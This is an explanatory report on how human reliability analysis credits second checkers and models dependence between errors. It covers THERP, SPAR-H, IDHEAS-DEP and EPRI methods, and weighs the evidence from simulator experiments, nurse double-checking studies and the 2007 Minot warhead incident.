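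Later guidance for a different method is more explicit. In *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis*, Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter (2016) describe how analysts estimate whether someone will correct a control room operator's misunderstanding or oversight. For some combinations of error and checker, analysts use a fixed value, often 0.5, whatever level of dependence they have chosen. For others, they calculate a conditional HEP with THERP's equations or give no credit. For example, an extra crew member gets a fixed 0.5 for catching a skipped step in a procedure but no credit for catching misread data. Because the values are labelled this way, analysts can see which ones they should not adjust. Presley and colleagues nevertheless report that estimates for similar actions at different plants could differ by orders of magnitude, depending on how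 each analyst applied the recovery credit.

### Adding a check to an event tree

Analysts using THERP draw the possible errors as an event tree. Each task is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and the forks follow the order of the work. Every probability after the first fork is conditional on the earlier outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence.

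Bell and Swain recommend leaving checks and other recovery factors off the tree at first. If the probability of an uncorrected error is already too low to matter for the plant's safety, the analyst can drop that sequence without studying how someone might catch the error. This shortcut is safe because leaving out a check can only make the estimate too high. But analysts then look for recovery credit mainly in the sequences that seem most dangerous, where they may also feel the most pressure to find some.

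The analyst adds the valve inspection as another fork on the branch for the operator's omission. The inspector notices the closed valve with probability 0.9, and a dashed line leads back to the success path. The inspector misses it with probability 0.1, and the failure path continues with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Boring and Gertman stress that this multiplication applies to the individual subtask, so a check on one valve doesn't lower the probability of the other errors in the sequence.

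A second operator in the control room also counts as a recovery factor. In an example where a crew responds to a small leak of reactor coolant, Bell and Swain assume high dependence between the two operators and low to moderate dependence between the operators and the shift supervisor. They also double most of the HEPs because the crew is under stress, so the probability of an omission might rise from 0.01 to 0.02. By the handbook's equation, a highly dependent second operator then misses the omission with probability 0.51. This brings the joint HEP back to about 0.01, so the second operator roughly offsets the effect of stress.

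Bell and Swain warn analysts against assuming that people will always do what they should. For valves, this warning matters especially when workers return equipment to its normal state. The THERP draft reproduces a checklist for evaluating written procedures. The checklist's developers found that up to three-quarters of undetected errors in positioning equipment occurred at this stage, when an independent check was also less likely. They wanted a second person to inspect the actual positions, because checking only tags and log entries was not enough. At one plant that Swain and Guttmann visited, workers moved many valves during shutdowns without tagging them, and a single person was responsible for restoring each one. Because nobody checked that person's work, an analyst could not claim the tenfold credit there.

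### Three chances to notice one mistake

The calibration example from the previous section shows that several chances to catch an error may not help much. A technician sets up the test equipment wrongly 1 time in 100. Each of three instruments then appears to need adjusting, which gives the technician three chances to notice the mistake.

Giving each chance the usual tenfold credit would yield 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. Swain and Guttmann's estimate is

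0.01 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.001.

They give credit only for the second instrument, which they expect to arouse suspicion. The resulting estimate is 100 times higher than the estimate with credit for all three chances.

Here a person catches their own mistake, for which the handbook normally gives little or no credit. This case differs because the second instrument provides new evidence, which rereading one's own work may not. The 0.1 does not come from the checker table, although it equals the value for a routine check.

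### The evidence for the checker values

Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that they had no objective data on how often checkers in nuclear plants miss errors. They relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of industrial inspectors from the 1950s to the 1970s. In those studies, inspectors missed between 10% and 70% of the defects.

The value for routine checks is therefore at the most favourable end of the evidence. Swain and Guttmann justify it by arguing that checkers in nuclear plants are usually less passive than assembly-line inspectors and usually know exactly what they are looking for. Detection rates in the studies were higher under both conditions. But inspectors did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, and errors in nuclear plants are about that rare, judging by the handbook's HEPs. This part of the comparison with industry suggests a miss rate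 above 0.10.

Swain and Guttmann kept the figure from WASH-1400 because they had "found no data to warrant modification" of it. A lack of data is a reason to leave the figure alone, but it does not show that the figure is right. The values for the other checks have even less support, since the one for checks without written material is simply double that figure and the one for one-off checks is half of it. The wide uncertainty ranges reflect some of this doubt. For a routine check without written material, the range runs from missing 1 error in 10 to missing 9 in 10.

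The rule for later checkers drew on one relevant experiment, in which experienced inspectors examined electronic assemblies repeatedly. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two found about 15% more each. If these are shares of all the defects, the second inspection missed about 73% of those that remained and the third about 63%. By that measure, the handbook's 0.5 gives a second checker too much credit, and its rule of no credit for a third gives too little. Swain and Guttmann did not apply the results directly because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, whereas they believed a second or third checker in everyday plant work would be less motivated.

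The 0.10 value nevertheless remained in use. Boring and Gertman list a standard 0.1 probability of non-recovery in ASEP, the simplified version of THERP that Swain developed in the 1980s.

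## Have later methods and data improved on the five levels?

Later methods give analysts more help in judging how strongly two tasks depend on each other, and the newest ones also address the causes of that dependence. Several still use THERP's equations, or a formula of the same form, to convert that judgment into a probability. Researchers have only begun to test those equations against data.

### SPAR-H's four factors

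SPAR-H, the simplified method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives analysts a table for choosing the level of dependence, which THERP leaves largely to judgement. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, list the four factors that the analyst considers:

- whether the same person or crew performs both actions
- whether the actions are close together in time
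- whether they take place in the same location
- whether new cues, such as an alarm, appear before the second action.

The answers lead to one of THERP's five levels, and THERP's equation for that level gives the conditional human error probability (HEP).

Suppose a control room crew fails to start a backup pump and must then open a valve to bring in water by another route. Each action has a basic HEP of 0.01. The same crew handles both within a few minutes, and no new alarm sounds in between. If the analyst's answers give a rating of high dependence, the conditional HEP for the valve is (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, and the joint HEP is about 0.005. Now suppose the valve can wait for the next shift and a new alarm draws attention to it. If the rating drops to low, the conditional HEP is 0.06 and the joint HEP is 0.0006, about eight times lower.

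The four factors stand in for the crew's understanding of the situation, which the analyst can't observe. Whaley and colleagues argue that separate actions depend on each other when operators misread what is happening in the plant and carry the same mistake from one action to the next. A new person, place or alarm may prompt them to think again, as may the passing of time, but these are rough indicators. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the handbook its staff use to assess incidents and inspection findings, notes that a ten-minute gap may make no difference, while a change of shift may matter a lot.

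Whaley and colleagues also tell analysts not to feel constrained by the table. Analysts may use a different level if they can justify it and write down their reasons, so the choice still depends a good deal on judgement.

Whaley and colleagues also reverse THERP's starting assumption. Swain and Guttmann considered dependence normal between small steps such as turning a switch. SPAR-H applies the same levels to larger units called human failure events, in which a component, system or function is lost because people failed to act or acted wrongly. Whaley and colleagues think independence is more likely between these larger units, and they want the analyst to find a specific reason for dependence, such as misleading instruments, before assuming any. They base this view on psychological reasoning, not on counts of failures. In the pump and valve example, an analyst who finds no such reason gets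 a joint HEP of 0.0001, which is 50 times lower than under high dependence.

According to Whaley and colleagues, SPAR-H's minimum levels for second, third and fourth checkers apply only when the checker stands over the operator's shoulder and the relationship between the two could affect the check, for example when they know and trust each other and the checker has no form to fill in. Whaley and colleagues could not think of a case in the NRC's plant models where the second human failure event was a check on the first. Analysts who use these models are therefore mostly concerned with one action following another, and the newer methods below were built for that problem too.

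### A floor under the joint HEP

Multiplying several HEPs can produce extremely small probabilities, even after an adjustment for dependence. In 2005 the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* suggested a minimum joint HEP of about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, for all the human failures in one accident sequence. Analysts would need to justify a lower value.

The reason was that analysts can't rule out shared causes that their models omit, "even a heart attack". Whaley and colleagues cite a rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties of about 1 in a million per hour. If an analyst claims that an operator has only a 1 in a million chance of failing at an hour-long task, that is about the same as the operator's chance of dying of a heart attack during the task.

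Real accidents give some support to the idea of a floor. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures that did little harm on their own. Common problems included poor command and control, inadequate maintenance and known faults that nobody had corrected. Risk models leave out many such conditions, even though a single one can impair several actions at once.

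A floor also keeps dangerous sequences in the results for reviewers to see. Risk assessment software discards sequences whose probability falls below a set threshold, so if an analyst wrongly treats several errors as independent, it may discard a dangerous sequence before anyone reviews it.

The main objection to the floor is that its value is arbitrary. Analysts have used both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and Presley and colleagues say that neither has a particular technical basis. Both match common thresholds in risk decisions, which is convenient but makes the problem worse, because the floor itself may then determine whether a plant appears to meet a safety criterion. A floor also gives the same value whether there are two chances of recovery or five, and it doesn't help the plant identify what to improve.

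Using a floor can also mean counting one cause several times. Suppose two combinations of errors could each lead to an accident, and the analyst raises the joint HEP of each to a floor of 1 in 100,000. The model adds them and gets 2 in 100,000. But if the floor represents a single cause that would produce both combinations, such as a crew member's heart attack, the correct total is 1 in 100,000. With 100 such combinations, the model's total would be 100 times too high.

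Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the floor out of the main calculation and then repeating the calculation with it. If the floor changes the decision, the analyst examines the sequences that caused the change and explains in words how the crew might fail or recover. This seems a better use of an arbitrary number, because the analyst uses it to choose which sequences to examine rather than to decide how dangerous they are.

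A floor is too low to catch many wrong assumptions about checkers. In the earlier example, where three successive checkers were wrongly treated as independent, the joint HEP equals the floor. The analyst would therefore have no reason to change it, even though it is one-fiftieth of the value given by the THERP handbook's rules.

The NRC's 2025 handbook keeps SPAR-H's table and the floor of 1 in 100,000. NRC staff may go lower if they have a good basis for assuming little or no dependence. The handbook also refers them to industry guidance that sets a floor of 1 in a million for very low dependence and no floor for independent errors. When rating the seriousness of an inspection finding, staff should first consult an expert in human reliability about, for example, whether new indications gave the crew new information, whether the shift changed, and whether a success in between suggests that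 the crew had corrected its view.

The 2005 NRC guidance also gave a rough expected range for the conditional HEP under low to moderate dependence: 3 to 10 times the basic HEP. For reliable people, this is far below THERP's values. If the basic HEP is 0.001, the guidance gives 0.003 to 0.01, while THERP's equations give 0.05 to 0.14, roughly 15 times higher. Analysts who follow different published guidance can therefore reach very different answers. The lower figures are closer in spirit to Easterling's proposal to multiply the odds of a second failure.

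### How the first failure changes the next task

The 2025 handbook also gives NRC staff the option of using *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021). Under this guidance, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, then recalculates the second HEP under those conditions.

The analyst first looks for five links between the actions: shared equipment or functions, closeness in time, the same personnel, the same location and the same procedure. If there are none, the actions count as independent. Otherwise, the analyst considers specific ways the first failure could make the second more likely. Each of these has a low, medium or high value, as in these examples.

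| Effect of the first failure | Value |
|---|---|
| The crew has a biased view of the situation | 0.05 |
| The crew has a wrong view of the situation | 0.3 |
| The crew has between two and three times as long as it needs | 0.01 |
| The crew has between one and two times as long as it needs | 0.1 |
| Peer checking or supervision becomes ineffective | 0.01 |

An analyst who lacks the information to choose a value uses the high one. For a quick estimate, the analyst combines the values with the basic HEP, k:

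conditional HEP = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

With one effect, this simplifies to d + (1 − d)k, which is THERP's formula. Several effects combine into one dependence weight in the same way. The mathematics has therefore hardly changed since 1980, but the analyst now builds the weight from named causes instead of choosing it from a list of five.

In the pump and valve example, suppose the first failure leaves the crew with a wrong view of the situation and two to three times as long as it needs. The conditional HEP is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.99, or 0.31. The joint HEP is 0.003, somewhat below the 0.005 for high dependence. The calculation also shows that nearly all the added risk comes from the crew's misunderstanding rather than the shortage of time.

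The method can give generous credit for a person's review of the crew's work. If a shift technical advisor is present and has reason to review the crew's actions, the analyst may completely remove the effect of the crew's misunderstanding, which lowers the conditional HEP from 0.31 to 0.02. This amounts to assuming that the advisor always corrects the misunderstanding. If the advisor missed it 1 time in 10, as the THERP handbook assumes for a routine check, the conditional HEP would be about 0.05, or 2.5 times as high.

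For a more detailed estimate, the analyst enters the changed conditions into IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's companion method for individual HEPs, and recalculates the second HEP. This avoids the broad low, medium and high values but requires much more information about both actions.

Neither version handles causes that exist before anyone makes an error well. Kichline and colleagues tell analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. They make an exception for a faulty procedure that is likely to cause the first error and gives no chance of recovery, and treat that case as complete dependence. But in the earlier example of misleading valve labels, the worker's failure doesn't change the labels, so an analyst who follows the general rule would ignore the labels when judging dependence.

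### Modelling the shared cause

With a Bayesian network, an analyst can model the label directly instead of choosing a level of dependence. The network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and the analyst can use it to revise the probability of a cause after observing one of its effects. In the label example, the worker's failure raises the probability of a bad label from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2, which gives the checker the same conditional HEP as before, about 1 in 4.

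In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) propose using these networks for dependence in general. They distinguish shared causes, like the label, from first failures that create a new problem, such as greater stress, and a network can represent both.

Cheng and colleagues' worked example is less informative than their proposal. In the example, a plant loses all alternating-current power, and operators follow a procedure and then open relief valves by hand. Stress and poor teamwork can affect both tasks. The calculation covers only the case where the first task succeeds, because otherwise the crew doesn't reach the second. The HEP for operating the wrong valve falls by about 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447. This overstates the change, because the calculation omits the division by the overall probability of success (0.987) that Bayes' law requires.

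By Cheng and colleagues' figures, learning that the operators miscommunicated while following the procedure would raise the chance that stress was impairing the crew from 33% to 79%, and the chance of poor teamwork from 44% to 60%. An analyst would then expect more errors on later tasks. These results depend heavily on the starting probabilities, which came from a questionnaire.

Another approach adds the shared cause to the plant model as an event of its own. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe a process from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research organisation. Analysts had previously searched their models for combinations of human errors and often found thousands or tens of thousands to assess. With the new process, they group actions that serve the same purpose and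 write a short account of one cause that could defeat the whole group. They then estimate the probability of that cause. The joint HEP is roughly

probability of the shared cause + product of the separate HEPs.

For the valves, the shared cause is a bad label that misleads both people, and the joint HEP is about 1 in 400, as in the original calculation. Adding a third or fourth person would reduce the estimate only if the analyst had reason to think the label wouldn't mislead that person too.

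Thornsbury and colleagues analyze seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. They estimate the probability of a shared cause in two ways. The simpler way uses the lowest probability of a thinking error among the seven actions, 0.00014, on the grounds that a cause common to all of them can't be more likely than that. This works best when the probabilities are within a factor of ten of each other, but here the highest is almost 200 times the lowest.

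The other way is to analyse the shared cause like any other error. The analysts considered missed alarms, misread data and skipped procedure steps, and judged that none was likely to defeat all seven actions. They then added an allowance of 0.0005 for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. This allowance has a large effect. Two of the actions, an early and a late attempt to switch off the pumps, have HEPs of 0.0018 and 0.00057. Multiplying these gives about 1 in a million, while the shared cause alone gives 1 in 2,000.

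The process gives a much clearer account of why people might fail together, but its main number in this example, 0.0005, still comes from older rules of thumb. EPRI's analysts started with 0.00001, the minimum joint HEP that earlier industry guidance gave for low dependence. They multiplied it by five because it was so uncertain, then by ten for emergencies shorter than an hour, in which extra staff may not arrive in time to help. The factor of ten reflects the usual assumption that extra staff would correct nine errors in ten.

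A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups. Thornsbury and colleagues also keep a minimum value for causes nobody has thought of, which they add as an event shared by almost all the crew's actions after an accident begins. A model that treats it as one event should count it only once, which would avoid the double counting that Presley and colleagues describe.

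### Estimates from a simulator

Yang and Park tried to measure dependence. They rearranged THERP's formula so that the dependence weight could be calculated from experimental results:

a = 100(m − wk)/(w(1 − k)).

Here a is the weight as a percentage, w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, m is the number in which both failed, and k is the basic HEP of the second action. Yang and Park count negative results as zero. If the first action fails in four trials, the second also fails in one of them, and k is 0.001, the weight is about 25%.

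The data come from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in which 36 students and 36 professional operators used simplified control room simulators. Yang and Park analysed only the students' results from one simulator, because the professionals rarely made errors on such a simple system. The students had to raise a reactor's power from 2% to 50%. The paper lists eight pairs of actions as examples. In the table below, the number of first failures was calculated from the published rates.

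| Procedure steps | Trials | First action failed | Both failed | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 3.75 | 2 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 1.9 | 1 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

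(The fractions can't be real counts. They suggest that the two failure rates for those pairs came from slightly different sets of trials.)

All eight estimated weights are above the 14% that THERP assigns to moderate dependence, but six are based on only one joint failure each and the other two on two each. For steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2, one student failed both steps. If that student had got the second step right, the estimate would have been zero instead of 100%.

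The standard 95% confidence intervals for such counts are very wide. One joint failure out of five first failures gives an interval of 0.5% to 72% for the conditional HEP, and one out of one gives 2.5% to 100%. These data also could not have shown low dependence. When the first action fails five times or fewer, the smallest possible estimate above zero is about 20%, so a true weight of 5% would be estimated as either zero or far too high.

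The assumed basic HEP is another weakness. Yang and Park set k to 0.001, SPAR-H's standard value for a simple action, because they believed dependence already affected every action in the experiment. Yet students failed step 8.4 in a third of the trials. If the step is simply hard for students, many of the failures that followed an earlier error would have happened anyway, and using the formula would wrongly attribute them to dependence.

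THERP's equations can avoid this problem, because the dependence weight equals the second step's failure rate after a failure on the first step minus its failure rate after a success. For steps 4.1 and 8.4, students failed the second step about half the time after failing the first. If the published rates cover the same trials, they also failed it about a quarter of the time after getting the first right. The weight would then be roughly 25%, half of Yang and Park's estimate. For steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 it remains 100%, because only students who had failed the first step failed the second. Strong dependence is plausible there because the steps are consecutive and on the same screen.

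Yang and Park then used a regression to see which features of a pair of actions were associated with a higher weight. The baseline was a weight of 94% for two actions that matched on all six features.

| Feature that differs between the actions | Change in weight (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the screen | −26 | Yes |
| Page of the procedure | −6 | No |
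| Cognitive activity, such as diagnosing or carrying out a step | +28 | Yes |
| Type of task | −40 | Yes |
| Type of component | +9 | No |
| Type of error | −22 | Yes |

The result for screen area fits the THERP guideline that dependence increases when tasks are close together in space. The result for cognitive activity is more surprising. Yang and Park suggest that operators often diagnose a problem and act on it as one continuous task, so a mistake in the diagnosis carries over into the action.

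The regression is too unreliable to support new rules. It explains only about 37% of the variation between pairs, and it predicts an impossible weight of 122% for two actions that differ only in cognitive activity. Yang and Park list eight pairs, but their significance figures imply that they used about 45. Those pairs came from 11 actions by a small group of students, so one student's poor performance could affect many of them. A standard regression treats each pair as independent evidence, so it overstates how certain the results are. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and plan to add more data.

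Even with more trials, this experiment would not show how well one person checks another. Each trial followed one student through a series of actions. A student with weak skills may fail several of them, which makes the errors coincide, whereas a checker has different skills from the person being checked. But a checker may also see a colleague's answer and trust it, and the experiment had no equivalent of this. Yang and Park mention two larger collections of simulator data, HuREX and SACADA, and suggest using plants' event reports as well. Any of these sources could measure a checker's conditional HEP only if it recorded the checks that missed an error as well as those that caught one.

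## How well do second human checkers work in practice?

Most evidence on second checkers comes from hospitals, because many require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, and nurses give medicines often enough for researchers to watch thousands of doses. In most hospital studies, the second nurse catches far fewer errors than the nine in ten that the THERP handbook assumes for a routine check.

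### What nurses do when a second check is mandatory

In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Under its policy, the second nurse had to check the order, the dose calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing any details from the nurse who prepared it.

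The nurses completed a second check for 93.5% of these doses, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Another 92.5% of the doses had a primed check, in which the second nurse learned at least one detail, such as the drug's name, from the first. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an opinion article by the researcher who led the study, cites these results to argue that hospitals should require fewer double checks.

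Priming saves time. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes it as a practical way to satisfy a rule that two registered nurses must sign for each medicine. Some nurses saw little point in repeating the whole process for a familiar patient and drug. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but if the dose was wrong on Wednesday, nurses who reason this way repeat the error from shift to shift.

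*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules and how hospitals have tried to improve compliance. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no second nurse available. Nurses also judged the risk for themselves, and were more likely to ask for a check if the drug seemed dangerous or the calculation was difficult, and less likely if they knew the drug well or trusted their colleagues.

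An overall compliance rate can hide a gap at an important step. In a British children's hospital that Zhao and colleagues cite, nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time. But they independently checked the dose, where a second calculation could be especially useful, only 30% of the time.

### Do fewer errors get past two nurses than one?

The Sydney researchers compared the observers' notes with each patient's medical record. They counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for wrong timing. One dose could contain several errors.

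| Hospital's rule | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double check mandatory | Double check, almost always primed | 3,332 | 72 |
| Double check mandatory | Incomplete check or none | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | Double check, almost always primed | 416 | 29 |
| Double check optional | Incomplete check or none | 1,161 | 37 |

Where double checks were mandatory, they made no detectable difference to errors. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). There were too few independent checks to calculate a separate error rate for them, so the comparison is mainly between primed checks and single ones.

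If the second nurse had caught nine errors in ten, the double-checked doses should have had about a tenth as many errors as the others. The nurses did not skip checks at random and may have skipped them on simpler doses, but those doses would have to be about ten times safer to hide a benefit that large. A better defence of the check is that some errors happened after it, for example when a nurse set the speed of an infusion. Both nurses may also have regarded some departures from policy as normal practice.

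When the check was optional, the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check. A nurse who asks for help with a dose may get a more attentive check than one who needs a signature. But nurses were more likely to request an optional check when they weren't multitasking, and they may make fewer errors then anyway. The study adjusted for multitasking, but not for everything that might lead a nurse to ask for a check.

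An older trial also found a modest benefit from double checking. It covered about 129,000 doses on three wards for older patients, two of which switched between single and double checking. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite the trial's error rates as 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. If the single-check rate shows how often errors got past one nurse, the second nurse missed about 71% of them. Double checking prevented roughly one error per 1,160 doses, and the trial's researchers doubted that this mattered clinically.

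The two studies' error rates differ more than 200-fold. The studies covered different drugs and patients, and they also detected errors differently. The older trial relied on charts and incident reports, which probably missed many errors that an observer at the bedside would have seen. If nurses are less likely to report an error when two of them have signed for it, these records would also exaggerate the benefit of double checking.

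According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2020 systematic review of hospital studies found too little evidence to say whether double checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single checking. It rated only three studies as good. One found fewer errors with double checking, one found no significant difference, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rules.

Results from other industries are no better. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies outside healthcare: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing tasks and four psychology experiments on proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of these studies. Small studies can easily fail to detect a modest benefit, but if two people had worked independently and with full effort,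 the benefit should usually have been large.

Removing a check is another way to test it. Westbrook cites a 2024 study, by Leah Konwinski and colleagues, of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, the researchers found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring, but other changes in the unit over the same period could have hidden a small effect.

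### Experiments with planted errors

The ward studies count errors that remain after both nurses have finished. To calculate the second nurse's conditional human error probability (HEP), an analyst also needs to know how many errors got past the first nurse and how many of those the second missed. Few studies record both. Researchers can get a better estimate by planting errors in a simulation, because they know how many there were to find.

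Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, ran 41 simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair gave sets of medicines with planted errors under two conditions, single checking and an independent double-check procedure, in random order. The nurses had 640 opportunities in total to detect an error.

The table below converts the published detection rates into miss rates. If two checks are independent, the predicted rate at which both miss an error is the single-check miss rate squared. The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate at which two safeguards fail together, divided by the rate predicted under independence.

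| Nurses | Missed by a single check | Missed by a double check | Predicted by independence | Coincident-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 1.3 |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 4.5 |

Overall, the double check missed about two-thirds as many errors as the single check. If the first nurse in a pair performed as well as a nurse checking alone, the second nurse's conditional HEP was 0.66. By THERP's formula, this implies a dependence weight of 0.49, almost the value for high dependence, even though the nurses followed a procedure designed to keep their checks independent. The estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in the double-check result alone allows a weight from about 0.3 to 0.7.

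However, the first nurse in a pair probably performed worse than a nurse checking alone. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs. This figure is consistent with the table because it describes the individual nurse's performance, and the two nurses together still found more errors than one. If the first nurse missed about 40% of errors rather than 34%, the second missed about 55% of those that remained. Some of the apparent dependence between the two nurses therefore comes from the first nurse making less effort.

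The less experienced nurses missed slightly more errors in double checks than in single checks, although the difference was not statistically significant. If it was not due to chance, the first nurses must have performed worse in pairs, or the second nurses must have talked them out of correct objections. Copying alone can't explain it, because a second nurse who copies the first every time leaves the pair no worse than the first nurse alone.

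In an earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either a drug that required a double check or one that did not. Not all the checks were independent. In the double-check group, 33% detected a wrong dose and 100% detected a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group.

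These differences are large but uncertain, because only seven pairs in one group and two in the other detected the wrong dose. The groups also gave different drugs, and the double-check group's drug was insulin, which nurses may treat with extra care regardless of the rules. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

### Skipped checks and checks that misled

A check can fail because nobody carries it out, or because the checker looks at the right thing and wrongly approves it. In the valve example, the checker might sign without visiting the valve, or might look at it but trust the worker's signature. Both failures leave a record with two signatures, so you can't tell from the record which one occurred.

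Researchers who watch a double check can tell whether the checker approved an error or never checked the step that contained it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were present when nurses did the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. The nurses checked and approved the step containing the error in 14 cases and didn't check that step in the other 15. Better compliance might therefore have helped with about half of these errors. The study doesn't show that the nurses missed every error, because errors they corrected in time might not have been counted.

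Skipping was more common in a simulation at Lausanne University Hospital. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants or physicians to prepare and give morphine to a mannequin. The researchers had planted four errors, each of which between 55% and 63% of the pairs detected:

- a wristband whose name and date of birth differed slightly from the record
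- a bottle past its expiry date
- morphine of the wrong strength or form
- an opioid allergy in the patient's record.

The researchers also watched for seven parts of a proper double check, such as speaking aloud and verifying the patient's identity. The median pair did one of the seven. Nearly half the pairs checked the dose, but only 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked how the drug should be given. Yet 95% of the pairs had drawn up the correct volume, while 40% missed the wrong wristband. The pairs therefore mostly double-checked something that people already got right. The study had no single-check group, so the results cannot show how much the second person added.

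A series of skipped checks also let six nuclear warheads leave a US Air Force base by mistake. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung from two underwing pylons for a B-52 bomber, six on each. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but the six on one pylon still had nuclear ones.

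Air Force and Defense Department investigators later traced the mistake through several stages. Planners had replaced one pylon with another, but the crew in the storage area used an outdated paper schedule that did not show the change. That crew had started inspecting the missiles when a transport team arrived early and towed the pylons away, without inspecting the missiles or checking that anyone else had. The munitions control centre then approved the load without verifying that the pylon was cleared to leave.

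The next morning, the bomber's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which did have dummy warheads, but signed for all twelve. The aircraft flew to Barksdale, where a ground crew discovered the nuclear warheads that evening. By then the warheads had been outside proper security for about 36 hours.

If an analyst had assumed that each of these four checks (by the storage crew, the transport team, the control centre and the navigator) would independently catch nine errors in ten, the calculated chance of a wrongly prepared pylon getting past all four would be 1 in 10,000. Under the THERP handbook's rules for successive checkers, it would be 1 in 20. Even that figure assumes that each person carries out the check, which mostly did not happen at Minot. Only the navigator's check resembled a misleading one, because its good result for one wing seemed to apply to both.

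An analyst can't estimate from the Minot incident how often such a chain of checks fails, because nobody counted the earlier flights on which crews took the same shortcuts with correctly prepared missiles. Those shortcuts would have caused no visible harm, and each crew would have had a little more reason to trust the others.

### Why two people miss the same error

At least four mechanisms can make a second person miss what the first one missed. The checker may expect the first answer to be right, or may defer to a colleague of higher rank. Both people may take less care because they share the responsibility. Or the error may be hard for anyone to detect.

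A safety review at a British nuclear company, described in *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018), found signs of the first three. Operating records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking activities. Checks had become habitual, with little real scrutiny of the other person's work. Staff relied on someone else to spot errors, and people checking the work of someone senior did not always raise concerns. Two-person checks had become so superficial that operators also took other safety-critical checks less seriously, including those meant to be independent. The paper gives no rates for these problems, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

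The best evidence on the effect of expectation comes from comparisons of independent and shared checks. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, pairs who checked independently also found both errors more often than pairs who used a primed check, but the pairs had chosen their own method.

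Neither study isolates the effect of seeing the first answer, because people who work together may also defer to each other or make less effort. A better experiment would show some checkers a wrong answer and others no answer, then compare how often each group missed the error. The Sydney study had too few independent checks to settle the question either.

The evidence on deference comes mainly from interviews and observation. In one study that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses at a children's hospital in New Zealand described junior nurses as reluctant to challenge senior ones. A checker who defers may see the error and say nothing. A simulation that scores only what people say aloud would count this as a missed error, although better eyesight, lighting or checklists would not have made the checker speak up.

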